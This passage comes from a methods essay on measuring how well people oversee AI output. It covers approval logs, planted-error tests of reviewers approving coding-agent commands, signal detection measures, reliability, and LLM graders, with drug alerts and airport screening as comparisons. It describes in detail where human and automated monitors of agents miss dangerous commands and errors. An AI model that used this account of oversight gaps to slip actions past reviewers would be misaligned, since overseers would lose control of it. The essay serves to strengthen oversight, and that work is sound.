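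The approval rate also excludes actions taken without a prompt, so a user who approves everything in advance never appears in the log as a careless reviewer. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that approves some shell commands automatically, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that automatic approval was a contributing factor in 80 of them.

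A company also cannot assume that people who check one kind of output carefully will check another. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of agent action without a close look. This matters because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code.

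### Hospital drug alerts

Hospitals have studied override rates for much longer. When a doctor prescribes a drug, software may warn that the dose is too high or that the patient is allergic to it. The doctor overrides the warning by prescribing the drug anyway. Researchers can then ask clinicians to judge from the patient's record whether the override was appropriate.

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 such studies. Doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts, and clinicians judged between 29% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. The share judged appropriate varied widely by type of alert. For allergy alerts, it was at least 63% in every study that reported a figure, while for drug interaction alerts it ranged from 0% to 95%. These judgements seem to be related to patient harm, since the review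 reports 16.5 cases of harm per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones.

A high override rate doesn't identify bad doctors. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* sampled 496 overrides of drug interaction alerts from the 62 providers who overrode alerts most often, and reviewers judged 68% of the overrides appropriate.

Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, also judged whether each alert had been worth raising. A doctor, a pharmacist and a nurse examined 382 alerts from an emergency department in Seoul.

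| | Doctor heeded the alert | Doctor overrode it | Reviewers could not judge the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant alert | 13 | 15 | 0 |
| Irrelevant alert | 8 | 340 | 6 |

Doctors overrode 92.9% of the alerts, and the reviewers judged 92.4% of the doctors' responses appropriate. Neither figure is much use for judging the doctors' attention. A doctor who overrode every alert without reading it would have responded appropriately to all 354 irrelevant ones, or 92.7% of the total, which is slightly better than the real doctors did. Their responses to the relevant alerts are more informative. They heeded 13 of 28, or 46% (95% confidence interval about 30% to 64%).

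Park and colleagues picked drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the percentages don't describe the whole hospital. Their reviewers also agreed only moderately on whether an alert was relevant (a kappa of 0.47, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement) and less on whether the response was appropriate (0.28). The studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed reported higher kappas, from 0.79 to 0.97. Experts can supply the right answers that a log lacks, but the bank would have to check that its own experts agree.

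The Seoul data also show that a log can miscount overrides. The log recorded 182 of the 382 alerts as heeded, but at least 155 of those were overrides. In most of these cases, doctors had withdrawn the prescription and then issued the same one again within 48 hours.

### Separating skill from suspicion

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose analysing oversight with signal detection theory, which models how people tell a signal from background noise. Here the signal is an error in the AI's output. The theory separates sensitivity (how well overseers can tell faulty outputs from sound ones) from response bias (how readily they report an error given the evidence they see).

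In the simplest version, every recommendation gives the loan officer some impression of how suspicious it is. Sound recommendations vary around a low average and faulty ones around a higher average, and both follow bell curves of the same width. She overrules whenever her suspicion passes a threshold. The catch rate is the part of the faulty curve above the threshold, and the false-refusal rate is the part of the sound curve above it. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations:

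d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-refusal rate).

The function z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) about −1. The threshold's position is

c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false-refusal rate)].

It is 0 when the threshold lies midway between the averages and positive when she demands stronger evidence before overruling.

| Officer | Catch rate | False-refusal rate | d′ | c |
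|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 |
| Reluctant to overrule | 50% | 2.3% | 2 | 1 |
| Quick to overrule | 97.7% | 50% | 2 | −1 |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |

The first three officers are equally good at recognising faults, though their catch rates range from 50% to 97.7%. The reluctant officer and the one who guesses have the same catch rate but very different abilities. Likewise, the officer who stopped 34 of 40 planted errors has a d′ of 2.7 if she refuses 5% of sound recommendations, and 0 if she refuses 85% of them.

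The remedies also differ. Training in how the AI fails should help an officer with low sensitivity. An officer with a high threshold may already recognise the faults but hold back from overruling the AI because doing so annoys her manager. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) points out that a new interface can shift people's thresholds without changing accuracy or agreement with the AI.

The best threshold depends on how common faults are and what each mistake costs. In this model, the officer minimises the total cost by setting

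c = ln(sound cases per faulty case × cost of a false refusal / cost of a miss) / d′.

If d′ is 2, one case in 100 has a fault, and a miss is as bad as a false refusal, the best c is 2.3, and an officer who uses it catches only about 10% of faults. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false refusal, the best c is 0 and she catches 84%. A low catch rate is therefore not proof of carelessness unless someone has specified how bad a miss is relative to a false refusal.

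Langer and colleagues extend the approach from inaccurate outputs to unfair ones, which requires choosing a standard of fairness. A declined application might count as an error if the bank wants equal approval rates for men and women, but as correct if it wants equal default rates among the men and women it approves. The officer's catch rate would change with the standard even if she made the same decisions.

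A rate of 0% or 100% makes d′ infinite, so analysts adjust the rate before calculating d′. *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022) uses a common rule that replaces 0 with 0.5/*n* and 1 with (*n* − 0.5)/*n*, where *n* is the number of trials. Under this rule, an officer with a perfect record on 40 faulty and 40 sound cases gets a d′ of 4.5, and one with a perfect record on 400 of each gets 6.0, so the bank shouldn't use d′ to compare perfect scorers who took tests of different lengths. The measure also assumes bell curves that may not fit the data. Hofer and Schwaninger found systematic departures from the model in X-ray screening data, and they recommend reporting a second index, A′, beside d′ rather than relying on the catch rate alone.

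### One dangerous command

Anthropic's August 2026 post also reports one of the largest planted-error tests of people supervising an AI agent. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study, and they worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command did not run even if approved. The testers knew they were in a coding study and were being evaluated, but not for which behaviour.

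Only 143 of them, or 13.6% (95% confidence interval about 11.6% to 15.8%), refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

The design has several strengths. With more than a thousand people, sampling error can't explain the result. Even at the top of the interval, five in six let the command through. The study hid its purpose from the testers, who would have read more carefully if they had expected a trap. Each person saw only one planted command, so nobody could learn from an earlier one. And because the command was clearly dangerous, there should be little dispute about the right answer, unlike in the hospital studies.

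One item per person is enough to estimate a rate for the group, but it provides almost no information about any individual. A tester who refused may have been vigilant or lucky, so an employer couldn't use this test to decide who may approve commands alone.

The result is harder to extrapolate to real work. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and some may have assumed, correctly, that nothing bad could happen, which would make them less careful than developers at work. Knowing that they were being evaluated could have made them more careful, or keener to finish quickly. The planted command may also have had little to do with the task, which should have made it easier to spot. Some of these influences would make testers more likely to catch the command and others less likely, and the study can't separate them. The testers' level of experience is also unclear. Anthropic calls them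 "professional testers" in its text but "paid developers" in the caption of its chart, which Willison (2026) reproduces in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Anthropic published the result in a product announcement, using it to justify replacing manual approval. The post doesn't list the planted commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious they were.

Anthropic gives no false-refusal rate for the testers, which is the most important gap. Without that rate, readers can't tell whether the testers' sensitivity was nil, moderate or somewhere in between.

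| If testers refused this share of sound commands | d′ would be about |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2 |
| 3% | 0.8 |
| 10% | 0.2 |
| 13.6% | 0 |

The 3% row is a reasonable guess, because Claude Code's users refuse 3% of prompts in production. On that assumption, testers refused the dangerous command four or five times as often as an ordinary one, so they could tell the two apart to some extent but had a very high threshold for refusing. If they refused 10% of ordinary commands, they could barely tell the difference. These values are calculated as if all the testers were one reviewer. If their thresholds varied a lot, the typical tester's d′ would be somewhat higher.

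The fall from 17% to 5% is ambiguous for the same reason. If false refusals stayed at 3%, d′ fell from about 0.9 to 0.2, and tired testers had become much worse at noticing danger. If false refusals fell from 4% to 0.7%, d′ stayed at about 0.8, and testers had only become more reluctant to refuse anything. Anthropic also doesn't say whether it randomized when the command appeared. If it didn't, the people who got through 50 prompts may have been fast clickers from the start.

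The missing number should be easy to supply, because the testers also answered ordinary prompts, in some cases more than 50. Anthropic did report both rates for an earlier version of its automated check, which wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees and missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted.

A smaller study, *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), reports both rates. Twelve experts checked an AI's scores for teaching videos after the researchers planted errors in some of the scores. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and raised false alarms on 10% of the correct scores, which gives a d′ of about 1.1. They caught 29% of the smallest errors and 55% of the largest, so a single catch rate depends heavily on how large the planted errors are.

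### Planted threats at airports

Airports have run planted-error tests for decades. In threat image projection, the X-ray machine adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a passenger's bag. When the screener flags a suspected threat, the system immediately shows whether it was planted. European Union rules require extra training for screeners whose catch rate falls below a set minimum, and some airports also reward or penalise screeners based on that rate.

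Researchers had seldom asked whether the score deserved this much weight. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues examined 1,199,838 planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. When the average catch rate was below 90%, a screener needed roughly 100 planted images for a reliability of 0.7, which is usually considered enough for a first indication or for comparing groups. For decisions about individuals, the recommended reliability is at least 0.8 and ideally above 0.9. Reaching 0.9 took 357 images per screener in the first half-year and 728 in the last, when no screener saw that many.

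The number rose because the screeners' scores had improved. As more scores approached 100%, the differences between them shrank and the test could no longer distinguish between screeners. Buser and colleagues couldn't determine whether the screeners had become better at finding threats or had learned to recognize the stored images. They advise airports to replace the easy images when the average catch rate nears 90%.

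At this airport, 2.9% of bags had a planted threat. If the same share of a bank officer's 200 weekly recommendations were planted errors, she would see about six a week. It would take about 17 weeks to reach 100 and more than a year to reach 357. The planted errors may vary in difficulty more or less than X-ray images do, so the bank would have to estimate its own numbers.

Buser and colleagues also compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. A screener whose catch rate on planted images was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. The bank has no such evidence to support its extrapolation from planted to real errors. The result supports using the scores to compare screeners, but not to estimate what share of real items they catch, because screeners caught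 a smaller share of the real items (79%) than of the planted images.

Even this long-established test lacks a false-refusal rate. The system recorded only how many ordinary bags screeners rejected in total, and many of those contained too much liquid or an undeclared laptop, so Buser and colleagues could not calculate d′ either.

### When faults are rare

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts an earlier experiment in which searchers missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in half of the displays, but 30% when they appeared in 1%.

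*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people required much more evidence before reporting one, a shift of 1.8 standard deviations. Their sensitivity showed no reliable change. Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, so 1.8 is probably too high, but the direction is well established. There was no sign that professionals such as radiologists avoided the shift. When targets are rare, feedback after every display mostly confirms that there was nothing to find, and shifts were larger when people received this feedback.

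Most of these studies used targets in 2% to 5% of displays, in tasks such as looking for letters, weapons or tumours. Reading a loan file is different, so the size of the effect may not carry over. If the direction does, it is a problem for every planted-error test, because planting errors makes errors more common. Suppose one recommendation in 1,000 is dangerously wrong and the bank plants errors in 3% of the queue. The officer then sees about 31 errors per 1,000 cases instead of one, and may lower her threshold. Her catch rate in the test would then overstate the share of errors she would catch if the bank stopped planting them. Her d′ should change less, which is another reason to measure both rates.

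The same effect can be useful. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to look for a T among Ls, with a T in 10% of displays. When they mixed in 50 displays that always contained a T and pointed it out afterwards, the students found more of the other Ts, with hardly any false alarms. Later experiments suggested that the extra displays worked by making targets seem more common. However, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting targets did no better than having two people screen each case.

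### Choosing and disguising the errors

Becker and colleagues also had students look for two targets at once, a T and an O, and varied how often each appeared in the planted displays. The improvement for each target depended on how often the researchers had planted it. If the bank plants mostly income errors, its officers may get better at catching those while continuing to miss forged documents. The catch rate would rise, and the bank could easily mistake this for a general improvement. Besides matching the planted errors to those its audits find, the bank should add some rare but costly kinds and report the catch rate for each kind.

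The planted cases must also have a defensible right answer. Dong and colleagues altered 34 of the AI's scores, then discarded eight because experts disagreed about the right score or because spotting the error required knowledge from outside the video. These exclusions make the test fairer, but also easier than real oversight, where some errors are disputable and some need outside knowledge. Their comparison group also left out six scores that the AI had got badly wrong on its own. Natural errors like these are useful for checking whether people catch them about as often as planted ones.

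A planted error can also look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 planted images. They rated 34% as showing either a visible artefact, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or an implausible scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. This was 8% for threats projected into bags but 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray. A screener who learns to look for artefacts will score well without getting better at finding weapons.

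The bank could run a similar check by showing officers a mix of planted errors and real ones from past audits and asking which are planted. If the officers do much better than chance, the planted errors need revising before anyone uses the scores.

### Does reading time show review?

Logs usually record how long a case was on screen, and a company may want to present long times as proof of careful review. This has some basis. When targets are rare, people searching baggage images look at fewer objects and decide sooner that nothing is there, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. In the first experiment by Becker and colleagues, the students who found more targets after the intervention also took longer to report that no target was present, about 3.0 seconds instead of 2.8.

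However, making people take longer does not seem to help them find more. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists forcing people to respond more slowly among several remedies that failed to improve the detection of rare targets. Becker and colleagues cite studies that used eye tracking to show people which parts of the display they hadn't yet looked at, and that didn't help either. If a bank required officers to keep each file open for two minutes, its log would show reviews of at least two minutes, but the officers might not catch any more errors.

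Very short times are better evidence. An officer who approves a 12-page application in four seconds cannot have read it. Wu and colleagues used similar reasoning to clean their survey data, removing 251 responses from their open recruitment channel that were finished in under 13 minutes. Some poor responses still passed, including one with identical ratings across five blocks of questions and an answer that began "A strong survey response would be:". A time limit can screen out people who clearly didn't read, but passing it doesn't show that someone read carefully. The bank should also look at the whole distribution of times, since an officer who rushes 40% of her cases can still have an acceptable median.

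Review time is even less informative when the screen doesn't show what the reviewer needs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a prompt to approve running "python3 setup.py". The command looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains, and a developer can't learn what that code is from the prompt, however long they look at it. For each planted error, the bank should therefore record whether the officer opened the document that reveals the fault, then check whether opening it predicts catching the error better than time on screen does.

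## How far a score generalises across trials, occasions, people and settings

A bank officer who stops 34 of 40 planted errors in March might stop only 29 in April. She may have become careless, the April errors may have been harder, or she may have been unlucky. Before the bank lets her work without a second reviewer, it needs to know how much her score would change with other errors, in another month, or with another person or AI model grading her answers.

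### Splitting the variance

Generalizability theory divides the variance in a set of scores among its sources. Lee Cronbach and colleagues set it out in a 1972 book, and educational testers use it for exams in which several raters mark several tasks. For such an exam, *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) lists seven components: persons, tasks, raters, the three pairings, and the combination of all three, which also contains leftover error. A bank would replace persons with officers and tasks with loan cases, and could add other sources, such as the month, the branch or the version of the AI system.

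Which sources count as error depends on the claim the bank wants to make. For relative self-reliance (RSR), for example, a case is informative when the officer's first answer is right and the AI's is wrong. The case scores 1 if she keeps her answer and 0 if she gives it up. If officers keep half of these right answers on average, the variance of a single result is 0.25. Suppose this variance divides as follows.

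| Source | Variance |
|---|---|
| Lasting differences between officers | 0.022 |
| Differences in difficulty between cases | 0.060 |
| Everything else, including luck and an officer's strengths on particular cases | 0.168 |

If every officer judges the same seven cases and the bank only wants to rank the officers, a hard case lowers everyone's score equally and doesn't affect the ranking. The reliability of the ranking is 0.022 / (0.022 + 0.168/7), or 0.48. If officers judge different cases, or the bank compares each score with a fixed pass mark, differences in case difficulty also count as error, and reliability falls to 0.022 / (0.022 + 0.228/7), or 0.40.

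### How many cases a score needs

In the earlier example of 100 loan applications, only seven were informative for RSR. If an officer's true RSR is 0.5, the standard error of her score is the square root of 0.5 × 0.5 / 7, or about 0.19, so chance alone could plausibly put her score anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8.

The Spearman-Brown formula predicts how reliability improves with more cases. If a test has reliability *r*, a test *k* times as long has reliability

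*kr* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*].

Seven informative cases give a reliability of 0.40. To reach 0.80, the minimum usually recommended for decisions about individuals, the bank needs a test six times as long, or 42 informative cases. If 7 in 100 decisions are informative, that requires about 600 decisions, which takes three weeks at 200 decisions a week, provided the officer records her own answer before she sees each recommendation.

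Informative cases become rarer as the AI becomes more accurate. If the AI were right in 99% of cases instead of 90%, only 0.7 in 100 decisions would be informative, and collecting 42 of them would take 6,000 decisions, or 30 weeks. Planting wrong recommendations would shorten this time but has the drawbacks already described.

The formula assumes that the added cases resemble the original ones and that the officer doesn't change. Buser and colleagues compared its predictions with the observed reliability of screeners' catch rates at one airport, for up to 100 planted images, and it worked well. Reaching a reliability of 0.8 took 159 images per screener in the first half-year.

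Studies of reliance often use far fewer cases. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) calculated RSR and RAIR from the 50 predictions each participant made with AI advice. At the rates in the bank example, 50 decisions would give three or four informative cases for RSR and 13 or 14 for RAIR. That can be enough to compare groups, but not to describe one person.

Even a reliability of 0.80 leaves a wide margin around an individual score. The standard error of measurement expresses this margin in the units of the score:

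standard deviation of scores × √(1 − reliability).

With 42 cases, the officers' scores in this example have a standard deviation of about 0.17, so the standard error of measurement is about 0.07. An officer who scores 0.50 could plausibly have a true RSR between 0.35 and 0.65. If the pass mark is 0.45, the bank can't tell from her score whether her true RSR is above it.

### Repeating the test

The formula can't predict how much an officer will change between March and April. For that, the bank has to test the same people twice. The usual statistic is the intraclass correlation (ICC), which in its strictest common form is

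variance between people / (variance between people + variance between sessions + error variance).

Variance between sessions reflects a change that everyone shares, such as improvement with practice. It does not affect an ordinary correlation, because the ranking stays the same if everyone gains ten points.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, come close to a retest of oversight itself. They asked 36 people to complete six Python programming tasks with an AI coding agent, in two rounds of three. In one task per round, the agent's code contained a defect that the visible checks did not reveal. Participants fixed 28% of these silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. Between rounds, they saw the results of their first three solutions, so feedback and practice may both have helped. Similarly, if a bank shows officers their results before retesting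 them, the second test measures their performance after training.

The same data give little evidence of who is the better overseer, because two planted errors per person are too few to rank anyone. Sixteen people fixed one of these silent defects and missed the other. The published totals imply that, of the 35 people with a result for both, six fixed both and 13 fixed neither. If everyone had been equally able, chance alone would have produced about 18 who fixed one, five who fixed both and 12 who fixed neither. The correlation between the two results is only about 0.1, and with so few people the true value could be zero or as high as 0.4.

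Much of the variation came from the tasks. Participants fixed the silent defect in 8% of attempts at the hardest task and 75% at the easiest. The order of tasks also seemed to matter. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The difference remained after adjusting for task difficulty, but 11 attempts by six people are weak evidence. If it holds up, an officer's score depends partly on whether the AI has recently failed visibly, and the bank should spread its planted errors over many days.

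Airports have retest data over much longer periods. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, followed 74 screeners of checked baggage for 16 months. Catch rates on odd days correlated .94 with catch rates on even days. The correlation between the first eight months and the next eight was only .75, although each period contained about as much data as the odd or even days. These figures imply that roughly 75% of the variance in an eight-month score came from lasting differences between screeners, 20% from changes in individual screeners between the periods, and 5% from noise. The changes count as error if an airport uses the scores to certify people for next year, but it can ignore them if it only wants to know who performed well this year.

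Among 333 screeners of cabin baggage, the odd-even correlation reached only .33 after seven months, probably because nearly everyone caught nearly everything.

For questionnaires, the gap between sessions should be long enough for people to forget their answers but short enough that their attitudes are unlikely to change. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) retested a 13-item scale on 92 people after one week and on 122 after two. The researchers had calculated that they needed at least 90 people for a reasonably precise ICC, which is more than many validation studies retest.

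### Good for comparing screens, poor for judging officers

Psychologists call an experimental effect reliable when it turns up in study after study. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, showed that such an effect can be nearly useless for telling people apart. They had students complete seven well-known attention and control tasks twice, about three weeks apart.

In the flanker task, people report which way an arrow points while arrows around it point the same way or the opposite way. Conflicting arrows slow almost everyone down, but the ICC for how much they slow each person was only .40 in one sample and .57 in another. In the Stroop task, where people name the ink colour of a word that spells another colour, the ICCs were .60 and .66. One measure of whether people see the whole of a figure before its parts had an ICC of zero. Impulsivity questionnaires given to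 the same students had ICCs between .70 and .91.

A task that works well in experiments can be unreliable as a test of individuals because people's scores vary too little. An experiment works best when everyone responds to a change in the same way, since individual differences obscure the average effect, but a test can only tell individuals apart if they differ. Hedge and colleagues stress that low reliability does not make a task invalid for comparing groups.

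Suppose the bank gives 100 officers its old screen and another 100 a new one, and each officer meets seven informative cases. The new screen raises average RSR from 0.50 to 0.60. The standard error of the difference between the groups is about 0.03, so the improvement is clear. If two individual officers' scores differ by the same 0.10, the standard error is about 0.27, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The bank could reasonably use this evidence to decide to buy the new screen, but not to choose which officer to promote. If all 200 officers judged the same seven cases, adding more officers would not show whether the screen also helps with other cases.

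*See2Refine* (2026) found a similar contrast in ratings of the signals that automated vehicles show pedestrians. People rated signals that five AI models had designed for either a pair of eyes or a light bar on the outside of the vehicle. Cronbach's alpha across the models was above .90, but the ICC for agreement between raters was .13 for the eyes and .09 for the light bar. The researchers considered the ratings adequate for comparing models within one session, since each person rated all five, but not for uses that require stable scores across raters or sessions.

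A difference between two measurements can be less reliable than either measurement. In the flanker task, response times with and without conflict had ICCs of .62 to .74, and the difference between them had a lower ICC. Subtracting removes much of the variation between people and leaves the error from both measurements. Several reliance scores have this form, including an officer's accuracy with the AI minus her accuracy without it, and RAIR + RSR − 1. The bank should estimate the reliability of the difference itself.

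Redesigning a test can make individual scores more reliable. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* reports five experiments with redesigned tasks that made people process the conflicting information. A flanker task and a combination of two other tasks gave reliable individual scores in fewer than 100 trials. For the bank, this suggests choosing planted errors that good officers catch and weaker ones miss.

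### When a language model grades the answers

Suppose officers write a sentence explaining each overrule, and the bank has a language model decide whether the sentence identifies the real fault. The model is then a rater, and its grades need the same checks as a human rater's.

Simple agreement with human graders can mislead. If people judge 90% of explanations adequate, a model that marks every explanation adequate agrees with them 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

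(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Here chance agreement is also 90%, so kappa is 0. Human graders also disagree with each other, so the bank needs to know how often two of them agree before it judges the model. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, two of the researchers independently coded a sample of participants' messages to the coding agent and agreed on 75% of them, with a weighted kappa of .63.

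Even a corrected agreement figure may not show how harsh a rater is. A correlation doesn't change if a rater subtracts 200 points from every grade. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models grade 977 Portuguese student essays three times each, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. All 12 had similar correlations with the human grades, between .47 and .56, but the most lenient model gave 30 points more than the human graders on average, and the harshest gave 189 points fewer.

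Sunkavalli also divided the variance in the grades by source. Differences between essays and their topics accounted for 60.2%, the models' overall harshness for 16.7%, their reactions to particular essays or topics for 15.3%, and variation between repeated gradings for 7.8%. These shares are enough to calculate the reliability of a single grading for three different claims.

| Claim | Reliability |
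|---|---|
| The same model would rank the essays the same way again | 0.91 |
| Another model would rank the essays the same way | 0.72 |
| Another model would give the essays the same grades | 0.60 |

Averaging three gradings by one model raises the last figure only to 0.64. Averaging one grading from each of three models raises it to 0.82, because the models' differences in harshness and their peculiarities partly cancel out.

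Developers often report only the kind of reliability in the top row, which is the easiest to achieve. *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States* (2026), a study of language models that classify users' states, found single-run ICCs of .93 to .99 for several measures. It also warns against comparing these with ICCs for averages over several runs, which tend to be higher. Consistent scores can still be wrong, because a model can repeat the same mistake on every run. Sunkavalli found that even the best model's errors exceeded the disagreement between two trained people on three of four sets of English essays.

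The choice of grading model also affects conclusions about whole systems. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) examined 141 chatbot responses that three language models had graded for safety. The choice of grading models accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the estimated average grade, and the models' disagreements over particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. The wording of the grading instructions accounted for less than 0.5%.

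Researchers who use one grading model usually leave this variance out of their error bars. In Messing's applications to safety and political ideology, the conventional standard errors were 53% to 70% too small. Grading more responses makes the problem worse, because the interval narrows around an average that still depends on one model. Using three models and three versions of the instructions cut the projected standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Increasing to five versions and eight repetitions cost 120 times as much as the original design and brought only another 5% reduction.

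### From novices to professionals

Of the 22 studies of appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices or crowd workers, and seven simulated the AI instead of building one. Simulation lets researchers decide when the advice is wrong, but the errors they invent may not follow the pattern of a real system's errors, and a good overseer's job is mostly to recognise that pattern.

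Studies of novices may also reveal the opposite problem from the one experts have. *Understanding Collaboration between Professional Designers and Decision-making AI* (2025) summarises earlier research as showing that novices often depend heavily on AI advice, while experts tend to dismiss it even when this makes their decisions worse. If loan officers behave like those experts, an experiment with crowd workers would lead the bank to train its staff against over-reliance when they are actually ignoring good advice.

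Comparing novices and professionals fairly is difficult because researchers often change the task along with the people. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) tested experts diagnosing skin disease and lay people playing Blackjack. Any difference between the two groups' results could come from expertise, the task or the stakes.

Dissanayake and colleagues gave all participants the same tasks, which makes their comparison easier to interpret. Beginners in Python fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so these figures are uncertain. Experience with AI agents was not associated with fixing defects. When the bank reads a study of oversight, it should therefore give more weight to participants' skill at the task than to their experience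 with the AI tool.

Measurements can remain reliable outside the laboratory. Lohani and colleagues (2024) recorded brain activity, heart rate and responses to a simple detection task while 71 people drove partially automated cars on real highways. Retest reliability ranged from moderate for the detection task to excellent for the brain signal. However, the measures correlated only weakly with one another, so a driver who seemed overloaded on one measure might not on another. It was therefore unclear which of them, if any, measured the demand of the task as a whole.

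### Longer use and longer tasks

Most reliance scores come from a single session. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) points out that accuracy and reliance scores taken right after people use an AI can support conclusions only about that session. It cites research by Riedl and Bogert, who followed chess players over time and found that whether they improved or stagnated depended on how they chose to use AI feedback. Two players with the same score in the first week could therefore differ widely in skill a year later.

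Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that long use of automation weakens the attention, critical thinking and expertise that oversight requires. The bank can't use this position paper to estimate how quickly its own officers would lose these skills. It could find out by having officers decide some applications without the AI before the system arrives, then again after three months and after a year. Detecting a general decline requires only the group average, so each officer would need to decide only a modest number of cases.

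AI agents that carry out many steps raise a different difficulty. A loan recommendation is one output that calls for one decision, but Mitchell and colleagues describe agent users as facing plans, tool calls and intermediate results that arrive faster than they can review them. RAIR and RSR also require the user's own first answer, which often doesn't exist because users don't plan every step before watching the agent work.

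The steps also depend on one another. A person who misunderstands the agent's plan at step two will probably misjudge step five for the same reason, so counting each approval as a separate trial exaggerates the evidence. If an overseer judges *m* steps per session, and judgements within a session correlate at ρ, then *n* judgements are worth about

*n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With ten steps per session and a correlation of 0.3, 40 approvals are worth about 11. The bank would learn more from 40 short sessions than from four long ones.

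Errors in agents' work may also be harder to see. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of an agent that operates a computer. People missed small but important errors in the usual record of its steps. A redesigned display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), researchers grouped failures from a collection of 163,487 Reddit posts into 23 categories and asked 73 agent users about them. The users considered the more severe kinds harder to notice. This is their opinion rather than a measured catch rate, but it is another reason to include rare, severe kinds among the planted errors.

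An officer's score on single recommendations is therefore weak evidence that she can supervise an agent. To use the score that way, the bank would have to test the same officers on both kinds of work and show that the scores agree.

### When an update calls for new evidence

Updating a grading model can change everyone's score. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models, and the average grade shifted in every pair, by between 19 and 133 points out of 1,000. The largest shift was between two versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, 4.5 and 4.6. A school that switched between them would have seen its students' writing scores fall by about three-quarters of a standard deviation with no change in the essays.

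The bank can guard against this with little effort. It keeps a fixed set of explanations that people have already graded, has the old and new models grade them, and compares the results before mixing the two models' scores. With 20 essays, this check detected four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, while the smallest needed about 100 essays. On average, correcting each version against 100 human-graded essays removed almost all of the false decline. The bank should also repeat the check on a schedule, because a provider can change a model without changing its name.

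An update to the AI system can make an officer's oversight score out of date, even if the officer hasn't changed. Suppose the old version often misjudged self-employed applicants, and a good officer learned to overrule it on them. The new version handles self-employed applicants well but misjudges seasonal workers. Her habit now makes decisions worse, and her high score reflects a skill that the job no longer needs.

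The bank should therefore run both versions on the same settled applications before officers see the new one. If the update changes the kinds of error, how common they are, what the screen shows, or what the system may do without approval, the bank should plant new errors and score the officers again. Officers who had permission to work alone should have a second reviewer again until they have new scores. If none of these four things has changed beyond limits the bank set in advance, a smaller check on the average catch rate is enough.

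Even that check has to be large enough to detect a change that matters. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the average catch rate from 85% to 80%, the bank needs about 900 planted errors under each version, or three per branch across 300 branches. A single officer who sees six planted errors a week would need almost three years to see 900.

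## Testing a new score against other measures and outcomes

A score that holds steady across cases, months and graders may still measure the wrong thing. To find out, the bank has to compare the score with something outside the test. Five kinds of comparison are common, and each starts with a prediction. The bank might make the following predictions about the catch rate on planted errors.

| Evidence | Prediction about officers' catch rates |
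|---|---|
| Convergent | They correlate with another measure of error detection, such as results in a drill where auditors watch officers review old files |
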